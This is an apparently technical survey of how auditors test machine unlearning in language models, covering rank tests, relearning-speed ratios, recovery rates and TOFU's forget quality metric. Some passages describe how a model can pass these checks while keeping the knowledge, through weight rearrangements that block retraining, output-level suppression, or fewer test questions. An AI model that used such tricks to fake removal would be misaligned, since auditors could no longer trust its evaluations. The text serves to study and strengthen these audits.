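The test scores each fact by −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The unit is the nat. An increase of one nat means that the probability has fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so a lower score means better knowledge. The test then has three steps:

1. For each of the four forgotten facts, subtract the base model's score from the unlearned model's score. The base model is the one from before either set of facts was taught.
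2. Do the same for 16 facts that neither model has learned.
3. Put all 20 differences in order. If the forgotten facts are no better known than the new ones, the four should be scattered at random among the other 16. If they cluster at the low end, the model still knows something about them.

The p-value is the chance that a random order would put the four at least as low as they are. If they take the four lowest places, the p-value is 1 in 4,845. With too few new facts, even this order would not be significant.

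Subtracting the base model's score corrects for some sentences being harder to predict than others. Comparing the two groups within the same unlearned model should distinguish forgetting from general damage. If unlearning has made the model worse at predicting everything, both groups' scores should rise.

Yang and Yeung checked the test on models whose state they knew, using phrasings set aside for this purpose. It rejected the original model in all 45 combinations and accepted the never-trained model in 44. But in 28 of the 45, it also accepted a crude form of suppression that left the original model's knowledge intact and subtracted a fixed amount from its scores for the answers to be forgotten. The test detects only answers that are too likely, so it misses answers that have become suspiciously unlikely. Passing therefore doesn't establish that the knowledge is absent, and Yang and Yeung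 use a separate margin to judge whether a model that passes is close enough to a never-trained one.

### Held-out paraphrases

The phrasing of the questions matters as much as the choice of facts. A common check asks whether an unlearned model behaves like a never-trained one on the sentences used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung took unlearned models that did well on this check and tested them on paraphrases used in neither training nor unlearning. On average, the scores for the forgotten facts were 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which means the models gave the correct answers about 17 times (e^2.82) the probability expected without the knowledge.

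Many of these models had learned to avoid particular sentences. The rank test rejected 77% to 87% of the models produced by unlearning methods that make chosen sentences less likely. Methods that edit the weights more directly carried over better to new phrasings but did more damage to the facts the models were supposed to keep.

Testing on held-out facts, which are left out of the recovery attempt, keeps the auditor from crediting the unlearned model with something it has just learned. The auditor should also test with held-out paraphrases, which are phrasings not used in the unlearning, to avoid mistaking a blocked sentence for a missing fact. Because the developer chooses the sentences used in the unlearning, the auditor should write new ones and keep them secret until the test.

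The design needs a copy of the model from before the model learned the forget set. A company that added customer records in a late round of training may have such a copy, but one that wants to remove knowledge learned in the main training will not. Yang and Yeung also used nonsense facts, with only four to forget in each model, so a real audit would be less clear-cut.

### When never-taught facts set the wrong standard

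The comparison with new facts assumes that the forgotten facts would be just as unfamiliar to a model never trained on them. Suppose the forget set contains the birthplace of an invented woman. Such a model could infer her birthplace if the retain set included the fact that she has always lived in Lyon, but not if the retain set contained nothing about her. New facts about other people would be equally unfamiliar to the model in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to determine which standard to apply.

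Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about choosing the best of several unlearned models. Let τ be the never-trained model's score on the forget set, which the auditor can't see. The auditor can see each candidate's score on the forget set and the original model's scores on new facts. The auditor can also retrain each candidate on the forget set and measure how much it then differs from the original model on other text. Under the theorem's assumptions, a rule that always picks an adequate candidate exists if and only if these observations determine τ.

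The proof covers two possibilities:

1. **The observations determine τ.** The auditor discards every candidate with a score below τ, because it knows the forget set too well. From the rest, the auditor picks the one that ends up closest to the original model after relearning. The theorem assumes that this candidate is close enough to the never-trained model, so the rule succeeds.
2. **The observations don't determine τ.** There are then two cases with identical observations but different values of τ, as with the woman in Lyon. Any rule has to pick the same candidate in both, since it works from the same numbers. The theorem assumes that no candidate is adequate in both cases, so the rule fails in at least one.

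The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, which Yang and Yeung call strong. If the two values of τ differ only slightly, one candidate might well be good enough for both. But the argument is useful even without much theory. If the auditor's observations fit two different standards, the auditor can't tell which one is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

New facts determine τ if the forgotten facts are unguessable, because a never-trained model should then perform the same on both groups. Deeb and Roger's independence premise is nearly the same condition, so both substitutes for a never-trained model depend on facts that nobody could infer from the rest of the training data.

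TOFU fails this condition. In the version Yang and Yeung used, a model has to forget 10% of the authors. A model trained only on the other 90% scored between about 0.5 and 2 nats on the forgotten facts and about 8 nats on the new facts. A gap of 6 nats is a factor of about 400 in probability. The rank test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three repetitions, and no realistic amount of forgetting would have let them pass. Yang and Yeung treat the result as "uncertified", not as evidence that all 16 had kept the forget set.

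They explain the gap by saying that the style of TOFU's answers makes them predictable. That is plausible, since the model was trained on answers about 180 of TOFU's invented authors. But the never-trained model hadn't seen the forgotten authors either, so it should predict answers about new authors roughly as well if they were invented in exactly the same style. A gap as large as 6 nats suggests that the new questions didn't match TOFU's style closely. Better-matched questions might narrow the gap, but they wouldn't help with facts that can be inferred from the content of the retain set.

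In the invented audit, using the wrong standard can change the verdict. Suppose the auditor writes 400 four-option questions about facts that no model has learned. After the recovery attempt, the unlearned model answers 28% of these correctly and 36% of the questions about the real held-out facts. The p-value for an 8-point gap between two separate sets of 400 questions is about 0.008, so the auditor would announce a recovery. But the never-trained model scored 32% on the real facts. If it would also score 28% on the new questions, half of the gap arises only because the real facts are easier to guess. The paired comparison with the never-trained model left a 4-point excess, with a p-value of 0.07.

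Yang and Yeung suggest a way to detect this problem without a never-trained model. The auditor gives the base model the retained passages that bear on a fact, then asks for the fact. If the base model now predicts it almost as well as the original model does, the fact is inferable, and new facts will set the wrong standard. In 25 runs with facts of varying inferability, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the never-trained and original models, where 1 is a perfect match in order. The average error was 1.7 nats, so the estimate is better at separating inferable facts from the rest than at correcting a score. Yang and Yeung planted the supporting passages themselves in those runs, whereas an auditor of a large language model would first have to find them.

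## Speed of relearning

Instead of comparing accuracy after a recovery attempt of fixed length, an auditor can fix a score and count how much further training each model needs to reach it. The relearning-speed ratio is

ratio = T(U) ÷ T(N),

where T(U) is the amount of training that the unlearned model needs and T(N) is the amount that a never-trained model needs. The unit can be steps, examples or tokens, provided it is the same for both. A ratio of 0.25 means that the unlearned model got there four times as fast.

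This measure also works for skills such as multiplication, which don't suit Deeb and Roger's held-out design. A speed test can train the unlearned model and the never-trained model on the same data, using the never-trained model's learning speed as the baseline.

### Why the count needs a denominator

Many researchers have reported only T(U), usually calling it "relearn time". The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines it as the number of epochs (passes through the data) that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on the forget set. Under the usual interpretation, which the survey gives, a short relearn time probably means that information remains in the model, and otherwise the model is close to one that never saw the data.

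Whether 20 steps counts as fast relearning depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the difficulty of the material and what the retain set teaches. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, point out that if a data set consists of faces, anyone can infer that the deleted pictures probably show two eyes. Similarly, a network trained only on the remaining faces might learn the deleted ones quickly because it has already learned features they share.

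In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) define the Anamnesis Index as the number of steps an unlearned model takes to relearn, divided by the number a retrained model takes. They stop counting once a model comes within 5 to 10% of the original model's accuracy, because some unlearned models regained much of it in a few steps and then took very long to regain the rest. They interpret a ratio near 1 as good unlearning and a much lower ratio as a sign of leftover information. A much higher ratio may mean that unlearning changed the model so heavily that the change is itself detectable.

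Their results also show that the ratio can fail when the denominator is tiny. For some of their image classifiers, the retrained model reached the target within one epoch, and the ratio for the unlearned model was as high as 212. All three ratios above 100 belonged to models that had also lost at least 18 points of accuracy on the classes they were meant to keep, so damage may have contributed. Another classifier still recognised 99.37% of the handwritten digits it was supposed to forget, yet its ratio was 1, the ideal value, probably because both models needed only the smallest amount of training the test could register. An auditor can avoid this by testing often and choosing a target score that takes the retrained model many steps to reach.

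### Runs that never reach the score

Suppose the recovery attempt in the invented audit lasted 200 steps and the auditor tested both models every 20 steps. The unlearned model first reached 32% after 80 steps and ended at 36%. The never-trained model first reached 32% after 200 steps.

| Target score | Unlearned model | Never-trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 80 steps | 200 steps | 0.4 |
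| 36% | 200 steps | more than 200 steps | below 1 |
| 70% | more than 200 steps | more than 200 steps | unknown |

Statisticians call a count such as "more than 200" censored. If the other model reached the target, a censored count still sets a bound on the ratio. Entering it as 200 would make the ratio in the second row exactly 1 and hide the difference. With several runs per model, the auditor can report the median count, which is usable as long as more than half the runs reach the target.

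The speed ratio of 0.4 is also less precise than it looks. With 400 questions, a score near 32% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The unlearned model gained 6 points in 80 steps, so at that pace it would gain 2.3 points in about 31 steps. The never-trained model would need about 78 steps for the same gain if it also started at 26% and improved steadily. If each score were off by one standard error in the wrong direction, the ratio would be (80 + 31) ÷ (200 − 78), or 0.91. The errors partly cancel because both models answer the same questions, but the audit's evidence remains weak even with the speed ratio.

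Published step counts need to be read alongside final accuracy. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many training steps various models needed to exceed 60% on a test of biology knowledge. Some runs have a count of 510 but a final accuracy as low as 30.7%, which means they ran out of steps before passing 60%. Other runs have a count of only 10 because training had wrecked the model by then, and a reader who saw only the counts could mistake these for the fastest recoveries.

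Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid the target score altogether. They add up the model's remaining error over the whole course of relearning:

delay = Σ [error after t steps − error of a fully trained model], summed over t from 0 to K.

The sum gives every run a value, even one that never recovers fully, but it mixes speed with the starting point. A model whose loss on the forget set starts extremely high can get a long delay even if it recovers within a few steps. Tran and Woo also treat a longer delay as better without considering how long a never-trained model would take. The delay also depends on the training algorithm. Tran and Woo designed two additions to existing unlearning methods to lengthen the delay under plain gradient descent. When they tested an image generator with a different algorithm, Adam, using both additions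 shortened the delay from 538 to 517 for one method and from 530 to 507 for another.

### Same outputs, different speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if unlearning worked perfectly as far as anyone could tell from a model's outputs. They did the experiment twice, with small language models that they trained themselves:

- **Language.** The original model had 100 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Korean was the forget set. The never-trained model had the same architecture and trained on 1 billion tokens of English.
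- **Arithmetic.** The original model had 300 million parameters and learned all four operations, mixed with English text. Multiplication and division were the forget set. In the never-trained model's data, more English text took their place.

They then trained the original model to imitate the never-trained model's outputs on both the retain and forget sets, until there was almost no difference between the two models' outputs. They also trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the same outputs.

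Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tested the models every five steps, repeated the training with ten learning rates, and compared the best result each model had achieved by each point. The original model that had learned to imitate the never-trained model relearned much faster than the never-trained model did. The randomly initialised student learned at almost the same speed as the never-trained model. This held in both experiments and at every learning rate. The results are curves, with no count of the steps each model needed to reach a fixed score, so they don't give a single ratio of relearning speeds.

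The random student makes this a strong experiment because both students imitated the same teacher on the same text, including the Korean. Neither the teacher's answers nor exposure to the text can therefore explain the gap in relearning speed. The students differed in their starting weights, and the faster student started from weights that had been trained on the forget set.

Equal behaviour before a recovery attempt doesn't show equal knowledge, even if the match is almost exact. Consider a toy model with two weights, a and b, and the output a × b. Suppose one copy has a = 0 and b = 1, and another has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output 0, so an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell them apart. Training towards an output of 1 changes a in proportion to b. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error moves the first copy's output to 0.1 and the second's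 to 0.001.

The faster student may have kept Korean vocabulary and grammar, or only internal features that make Korean easier to learn. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Either would be an influence of the forget set, which matters if the developer promised to match a model retrained without that set. If the developer promised only to remove particular facts, the auditor would still have to test for those facts.

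Lee and colleagues found the same contrast with ordinary unlearning methods. Models that had only been unlearned regained Korean or multiplication quickly, while random students that imitated them were much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as a never-trained model. The contrast was weaker for RMU in arithmetic, where the unlearned teacher still solved 6.8% of the forgotten problems and had become worse at addition and subtraction.

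They also tried a version that needed less compute, mixing random noise into the unlearned model's weights and then training it to recover its earlier outputs. Relearning generally became slower as they replaced more of the old weights, which supports the idea that something in those weights had made it fast.

### Slower than a model trained on filtered data

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported ratios well above 1 in *DETER*. They removed the 20% of a web text dataset that a classifier rated as most medical, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. Their new method, also called DETER, interrupted this training every 50 steps for one step that made some of the removed documents less likely. For comparison, they applied RMU to the filtered models after training.

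They then trained every model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. Each model got the learning rate that worked fastest for it. The ratios divide by the count for filtering alone:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | RMU after filtering | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 1.34 | 3.05 |
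| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 1.47 | 20.36 |

Every run reached the target, so none of these counts is censored. Each training step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered models needed only two or three steps. Without the filtered models for comparison, an auditor might have taken such a fast recovery as proof of hidden medical knowledge. Using so small a count as the denominator also makes the RMU ratios imprecise, since they rest on a difference of about one step. The result for suppression is much clearer, since at the largest size it raised the count from about 2.5 steps to 51.

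The RMU ratios are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearned models relearned faster than never-trained ones, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that had seen little medicine. These models had little medical knowledge to suppress, and RMU's main effect was to slow learning. If an unlearning method can slow down a model that lacks the knowledge, a ratio of 1 doesn't necessarily show that the knowledge is gone. The model may have kept some knowledge whose benefit cancelled the delay. A fairer denominator would come from a never-trained model that had gone through the same unlearning procedure.

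The filtered models are imperfect substitutes for models never trained on medical text. The filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test, but medical passages can remain in documents about other subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, the models needed 1.26 to 2.16 times as many tokens to relearn as those with document filtering. Part of that delay may reflect a real difference in medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the ratios don't show how much two models filtered the same way would differ by chance.

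### Interpreting a low ratio

A ratio well below 1 is evidence of residual knowledge, but related skills, among other things, can also lower it. Tran and Woo note that models pretrained on relevant data learn a new task faster than randomly initialised ones, even if both start with similar accuracy. The ratio controls for related skills if the comparison model is a proper never-trained model, which has the same related skills as the unlearned one, but not if it had less training or a different retain set.

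The starting score is a poor guide to relearning speed, although a higher one could also make relearning faster by leaving the model less to learn. In the experiments by Rosati and colleagues, an unlearned model went from 20.4% to over 60% on the biology test in about 20 steps. One of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models started higher, at 40.8%, but took 126 steps even at the fastest learning rate tried. The two models belong to different families, so their step counts give only a rough comparison.

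The unlearned model may also learn everything faster. The auditor can check this by timing both models on material that neither has seen. Suppose that in the invented audit, the unlearned model needs 100 steps to learn a set of newly invented facts and the never-trained model needs 125, a ratio of 0.8. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5, so the unlearned model would still relearn the forget set twice as fast as expected from its general learning speed.

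### Interpreting a high ratio

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than fast relearning is that it remains, because a developer can make a model hard to train without removing anything. Rosati and colleagues showed this with an unlearned model of 8 billion parameters. They rearranged its weights in a way that kept its outputs practically the same and moved scores on standard benchmarks by at most one point. Before the change, the model passed 60% on the biology test after 20 to 120 training steps, depending on the learning rate. When the change was strong enough, every training run broke down.

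The change must have left the knowledge in the weights, because Rosati and colleagues prove that someone with enough expertise can restore fast training by making the model larger. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the model had unlearned no more than it had before the change. In the toy example, the second copy likewise gives the same answer as the first but learns slowly because b is small.

The reason suppression during pretraining slows learning is less clear. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed models retain less medical knowledge than the filtered ones or just organise it differently. A worse starting point explains only part of the delay. At the largest size, the suppressed model's loss on medical papers began about twice as far above the target as the RMU model's, but it needed nearly fourteen times as many tokens. In another comparison, the variant with the higher starting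 loss needed less training. It began 25.23 above the target and needed 2.47 times as many tokens as filtering alone, while a similar model that began 8.11 above the target needed 3.35 times as many.

When the 521-million-parameter models first reached the target by matching the unfiltered model on medical papers, the suppressed model was still worse at predicting the answers to medical questions than the model with filtering alone. A different target score could therefore have given a different ratio.

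A high ratio refutes the claim that a model is indistinguishable from a never-trained one. It may also be useful to a developer who wants to make misuse harder, although even the slowest model in the DETER experiments needed medical text amounting to only about 0.01% of its pretraining data. Slow relearning is stronger evidence that knowledge is absent if the auditor knows how the model was made. The random students in the experiments by Lee and colleagues never had the original model's weights, so they could inherit only what their teachers' outputs revealed. An auditor who doesn't know a model's history should time how quickly it learns unrelated material, which would show whether it resists training in general. The auditor should also try to recover the knowledge without changing the weights, because a model that resists training may still reveal a fact when prompted.

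## Partial recovery

A recovery attempt often brings back only part of the unlearned material, and the auditor then has to report how much. In the invented audit, the unlearned model ended at 36%, compared with 32% for the never-trained model and 72% for the original. Depending on the formula, this counts as 50%, 23% or 10% recovery.

### Three recovery rates

Let A(U), A(N) and A(O) be the accuracies of the unlearned, never-trained and original models after the same attempt, and let c be the chance level.

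- **Plain recovery rate** = A(U) ÷ A(O)
- **Chance-corrected rate** = [A(U) − c] ÷ [A(O) − c]
- **Excess rate** = [A(U) − A(N)] ÷ [A(O) − A(N)]

Deeb and Roger report a plain rate of at least 88% for knowledge from the main training. The table shows the audit's results under all three formulas.

| | Plain rate | Chance-corrected rate | Excess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model at chance (25%) | 35% | 0% | −18% |
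| Never-trained model (32%) | 44% | 15% | 0% |
| Unlearned model (36%) | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| Original model (72%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Saying that half the knowledge came back would be misleading, because a model with none of the knowledge would have a plain rate of 35%. This baseline is c ÷ A(O), so it is higher when the original model is weaker. With four options, it is 25% if the original model answers everything correctly and 62.5% if it answers only 40% correctly. Correcting for chance matters less when the rate is high. For the original model in the invented audit, a plain rate of 88% corresponds to a chance-corrected rate of 82%.

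The chance-corrected rate has a simple meaning if a model either knows a fact or guesses blindly. A model that knows a share k of the facts then has an accuracy of k + (1 − k) · c, so k = (A − c) ÷ (1 − c). By this formula, the unlearned model knows about 59 of the 400 facts, which is 23% of the about 251 that the original knows.

The excess rate uses a different baseline from blind guessing: the performance of a model never trained on the removed data, after the same recovery attempt. It suits a developer who promised to match retraining without that data. The chance-corrected rate better fits a promise to remove the facts themselves, but it also counts anything the model learned during the attempt.

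Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less precise. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 43% to 57% for the plain rate, 13% to 34% for the chance-corrected rate and −2% to 22% for the excess rate. The excess rate becomes useless if the original model barely beats the never-trained one. If those two models scored 35% and 32%, the unlearned model's score of 36% would count as 133% recovery.

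### Gain and level

Many papers report the gain, which is the score after the attempt minus the score before it. All three rates above use the level, which is the score after the attempt. The gain and the level can rank unlearning methods differently, as can the excess and the excess gain.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports several examples of partial recovery. It combines unlearning methods with two additions, CIR and MCU, which steer changes away from internal patterns shared by many texts, because further training easily restores those patterns. On held-out biology questions, the score rose from 32.2% to 39.5% for one combination and from 22.1% to 29.7% for another. The gains are nearly equal, at 7.3 and 7.6 points, but the final scores are almost ten points apart.

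Gains are also hard to compare because a model that starts low has more room to rise. On the cybersecurity questions, one version rose from 20.2% to 37.2% without MCU and from 25.9% to 31.6% with it. The gains differ by 11.3 points, but 5.7 points come from the difference in starting scores.

The researchers therefore made a matched comparison. They saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning, ran the same recovery attempt on every copy, and compared copies that had started from nearly the same score:

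| Questions | Version | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2% | 29.6% | 6.5 |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% | 2.5 |

MCU still helped, but on the cybersecurity questions the difference in gain shrank from 11.3 to 6.6 points. The difference in level changed little, from 5.6 to 6.3 points, which is a good reason to judge by the level. The held-out sets had only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so the biology difference of 4.2 points equals little more than one question.

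A small gain can also come from a model that no longer works. Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model the same limited amount of further training and measured the gain on biology and cybersecurity questions. They also measured how much each version's perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text had risen.

| State after unlearning | Versions | Gain from further training (points) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
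|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.7 times the original |
| Changed but working | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 times the original |
| Wrecked | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 | roughly 100 to 1,000 times the original |

The almost unchanged versions gained nothing because their accuracy on the forget set was already within 1% of the original's. The wrecked versions could hardly answer any questions, so they gained nothing either. An auditor who ranked the 11 versions from smallest gain to largest would put these six first.

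The level identifies the unchanged models, which still score as high as the original, but not the wrecked ones, which stay near chance as a successfully unlearned model would. To detect the wrecked models, the auditor has to test something unrelated to the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou measure how strongly training on a text would change each weight, and how far unlearning altered that pattern. For ordinary text, the pattern changed by 11% to 15% in the wrecked versions and by at most 2.2% in the working ones. Perplexity separates the same two groups and is much easier to compute.

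### A few facts in full or many in part

A score of 36% can arise in different ways. The unlearned model might answer 59 questions correctly every time and pick answers at random for the other 341. Or it might do slightly better than chance on every question, with a 36% probability of answering each one correctly. If the facts are the home addresses of 400 people, the first model exposes 59 of them, while the second doesn't reliably reveal any.

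The auditor can tell these cases apart by asking about each fact ten times, with new wording and shuffled options, and counting the facts that the model gets right at least eight times. If the ten answers were independent, a model that was guessing would get at least eight answers right on 0.04% of facts. The model with 59 known facts would do so on about 59 facts, and the model with slight leanings on about two.

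The repeated test also detects recoveries that an average would hide. Suppose only four facts came back in full. The model would average 103 correct answers out of 400 and would reach the binomial test's threshold of 115 only about 9% of the time. The repeated test would clearly identify those four facts, with less than one false alarm expected among the rest. The auditor needs a strict threshold for each fact because there are 400 chances of a false alarm.

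Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use a stricter test of forgetting. They ask each question in 15 paraphrases, then again with three unrelated questions and answers placed before it. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails every time. This raised the measured accuracy of one unlearned model by 43 points compared with asking each question once. The rule suits their questions, which require a written name, date or place and are hard to guess. It would be useless for multiple choice, because random guessing on a four-option question asked ten times gives at least one right answer 94% of the time.

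The answers to a repeated question aren't independent. A model that always gives London as a birthplace will be right ten times out of ten about anyone born there, even without knowing the fact. The auditor needs to know how models that don't know it would answer that particular question, and a single model never trained on the fact is only one example.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built a test called RULI that supplies such a baseline for individual training records. They train dozens of "shadow models" that imitate the developer's process. For any given record, some shadow models train on it and then unlearn it, while others never see it but go through the unlearning of other records. Each model's confidence about the record is one data point, and the two groups give two distributions. If the audited model's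 confidence is s, the test statistic is

Λ = p(s | record trained on and unlearned) ÷ p(s | record never seen).

A high value is evidence that the audited model was once trained on the record. Each record has its own pair of distributions, so a record that is naturally easy to predict doesn't produce a false positive.

On small image classifiers, the results depended heavily on which records Naderloui and colleagues tested. They set the test's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of never-seen images. The test flagged 7% of randomly chosen unlearned images after a method that makes the forget set less likely and then repairs the model on the retain set. They then built a forget set from 600 images that models tend to memorise strongly and 600 that they hardly memorise. The test flagged 22.75% of the strongly memorised images and none of the others. Random samples contain mostly safe records,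 so an average over them is a poor measure of the risk to vulnerable ones.

Average accuracy was no better a guide. On that mixed forget set, another unlearning method was almost as far from a retrained model in accuracy (7.5 points against 7.75), but the test flagged only 8.5% of the strongly memorised images. These figures come from single runs. The ten-run average was 11.8% rather than 8.5%, so differences of a few points mean little.

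RULI tests the unlearned model without first attempting recovery. To measure recovery record by record, an auditor could apply the same recovery attempt to the audited model and all the shadow models, then compare them. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models for their image tests and acknowledge that testing individual records this way may be impractical for large language models.

How much knowledge an attempt restores may depend on what the unlearning changed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also measures recovery inside the model. For each direction in which the model's internal activity varies, it calculates the share of the shift caused by unlearning that further training reversed. This share was often above 90% for the few directions that account for most of the variation, and much lower for the rest. The researchers argue that the main directions carry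 patterns common to many texts, while the minor ones carry details of individual examples. If so, unlearning that disturbs only the common patterns leaves the details in place, and restoring the patterns brings the facts back. Their supporting theory simplifies training as a linear process, but the lower recovery with MCU is consistent with it.

### Near misses and answer formats

A written answer can be nearly right, and the scoring rule determines whether it counts as a success. In their test on fictitious authors, Hu, Fu and colleagues counted a success only if the missing book title appeared in the model's output. For the title "Le Petit Sultan", this rule would count "The Little Sultan" as a failure, even though a model would be very unlikely to produce that answer by chance.

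A near miss can carry almost as much information as a correct answer. Suppose an event could have happened in any of 100 years, and the model always answers one year too early or one year too late, with equal probability. Its exact-match accuracy is zero, but anyone who knew this pattern could narrow the 100 years down to two. The answer therefore carries log₂(100) − log₂(2), or 5.6 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the year. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires that zero bits remain, so by that definition the model has kept most of the fact.

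Word overlap is an unreliable basis for partial credit because it can penalize right answers and reward wrong ones. Singh and colleagues show that "Of France, Paris is the capital" gets a word-overlap score of only 0.17 when the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." They use a second language model as a judge, which marks an answer correct if it contains the key information, even when the unlearned model reveals a name in the middle of a refusal. Replacing the judge with another model changed the results by at most one point. For dates and quantities, an auditor could set a tolerance in advance, such as two years either way, and count how often a model never trained on the removed data also answers within it.

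The format of the answer can affect the result more than the treatment of near misses does. Feng and colleagues' optimised prompt reached 53.9% when scored by answer letter, 29 points above the 25% baseline, but only 26.3% when scored by written text. The letter score is better evidence of what the weights contain, since the model must have got the information from somewhere, although the prompt may have supplied some of it. The written answers are a better guide to what an ordinary user could get out of the model.

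When the answers are letters, an auditor can count how often the right letter is the most probable one, or average the probability that the model gives to it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the average. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 40% and each wrong letter 20% on every question scores 100% by the count and 40% by the average. The count can therefore make a faint preference look like complete knowledge. The average is also more sensitive to slight changes across many facts. A recovery rate is meaningful only if the auditor scores every model used to calculate it the same way.

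### Nine answers out of sixty

A result from Singh and colleagues shows how hard a small recovery is to interpret. They made a 3-billion-parameter language model unlearn 100 facts about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, by training it to answer "No idea". They then trained it on the questions and answers for two of the topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000, and they interpret this as strong resistance to recovery.

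Nine correct answers out of 60 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 27%. The original model answered 76% of all 100 questions correctly under the same strict scoring, so the plain recovery rate is about 20% (15/76). This comparison is rough because the original model had not gone through the extra training and its 76% includes questions on the two training topics. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval, because the 60 questions come from three topics, with 20 related questions on each. The result would also mean something different if all nine correct answers were about one topic instead of being spread evenly across the three.

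It isn't certain that the score was still rising between 200 and 1,000 steps. If the model kept its three early answers and added six, the p-value for the increase is 1.6%. If it lost two of them and added eight, the p-value is 5.5%. Both cases give the same total, so an auditor needs the results for each question to tell them apart.

Nine successes would be unlikely by luck if each question had a single written answer, but each had about 30 chances, since one success in any wording was enough. If a model without the knowledge had a 0.3% chance of success each time, independently, it would get 8.6% of the questions right, and nine or more out of 60 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Some answers also seem possible to infer from general knowledge. For example, the answer to a question about which international agreement influenced Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit is the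 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. A model that had unlearned the fishing dispute could still work that out, especially once further training had stopped it from routinely answering "No idea".

The comparison needs a control model that never learned the three held-out topics. It would have to go through the same 1,000 steps on the same questions, with the same judge scoring it on the same wordings. Treating the two results as separate samples, the difference from nine would have a p-value of about 0.03 if the control answered two of the 60 correctly, and about 0.06 if it answered three. A single lucky answer from the control could therefore determine whether the difference is significant at the 5% level. With three correct answers, the excess rate would be about 14%.

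The amount of knowledge recovered can depend on the training data used in the attempt. Singh and colleagues also trained their unlearned models on the retain set, which covers related events but not the forgotten topics. After this training, a model with 200 steps of unlearning answered 23% of the questions on the forgotten topics, while one with 400 steps answered 3%. The 200-step result is higher than the 15% from training on forgotten topics, so an auditor should try both kinds of data on the exact version the developer plans to release.

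A further test used only the Salem topic. After training on 2, 5 or 10 of its 20 questions, the model answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 held-out questions, respectively. Singh and colleagues conclude that the attempt recovers little beyond the facts supplied. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't rule out a recovery larger than the 15% found across topics, because the confidence interval for 1 out of 10 runs from 0.3% to 45%.

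## How small a difference counts as absence

After the recovery attempt in the invented audit, the unlearned model scored 4 percentage points higher than the never-trained model, with a p-value of 0.07. The lack of significance doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone, though the developer might argue that it does, because a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the p-value would have been 0.28. With five questions, an auditor would almost never find a significant difference, even if the attempt had recovered all the knowledge.

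To show absence, the auditor has to show that the difference is smaller than some limit. That limit is the equivalence margin.

### TOFU's forget quality

A widely used score gets this backwards. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced "forget quality", a p-value for which higher is better. An auditor computes it in four steps:

1. For each forget-set question, take the average probability that the unlearned model gives to five wrong answers, and divide it by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right answer. Both are adjusted for length. This is the truth ratio, and a low value means that the model favours the right answer.
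2. Do the same for a never-trained model.
3. For every possible value, compare the share of questions with a truth ratio at or below it in the two models. The largest difference between the shares is D.
4. Turn D into a p-value with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose null hypothesis is that both sets of truth ratios come from the same distribution.

Maini and colleagues read a high p-value as strong forgetting, and later papers commonly treat anything above 0.05 as a pass. With n questions, the p-value is roughly 2 · exp(−n · D²), an approximation that *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives, so it falls quickly as n grows. TOFU has 20 questions for each invented author and forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors:

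| Questions | Largest D that still passes | Forget quality if D is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.095 | 0.0002 |

A model with a D of 0.15 passes easily on the smallest forget set and fails on the other two, although it is equally far from the never-trained model in all three cases. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to ask fewer questions.

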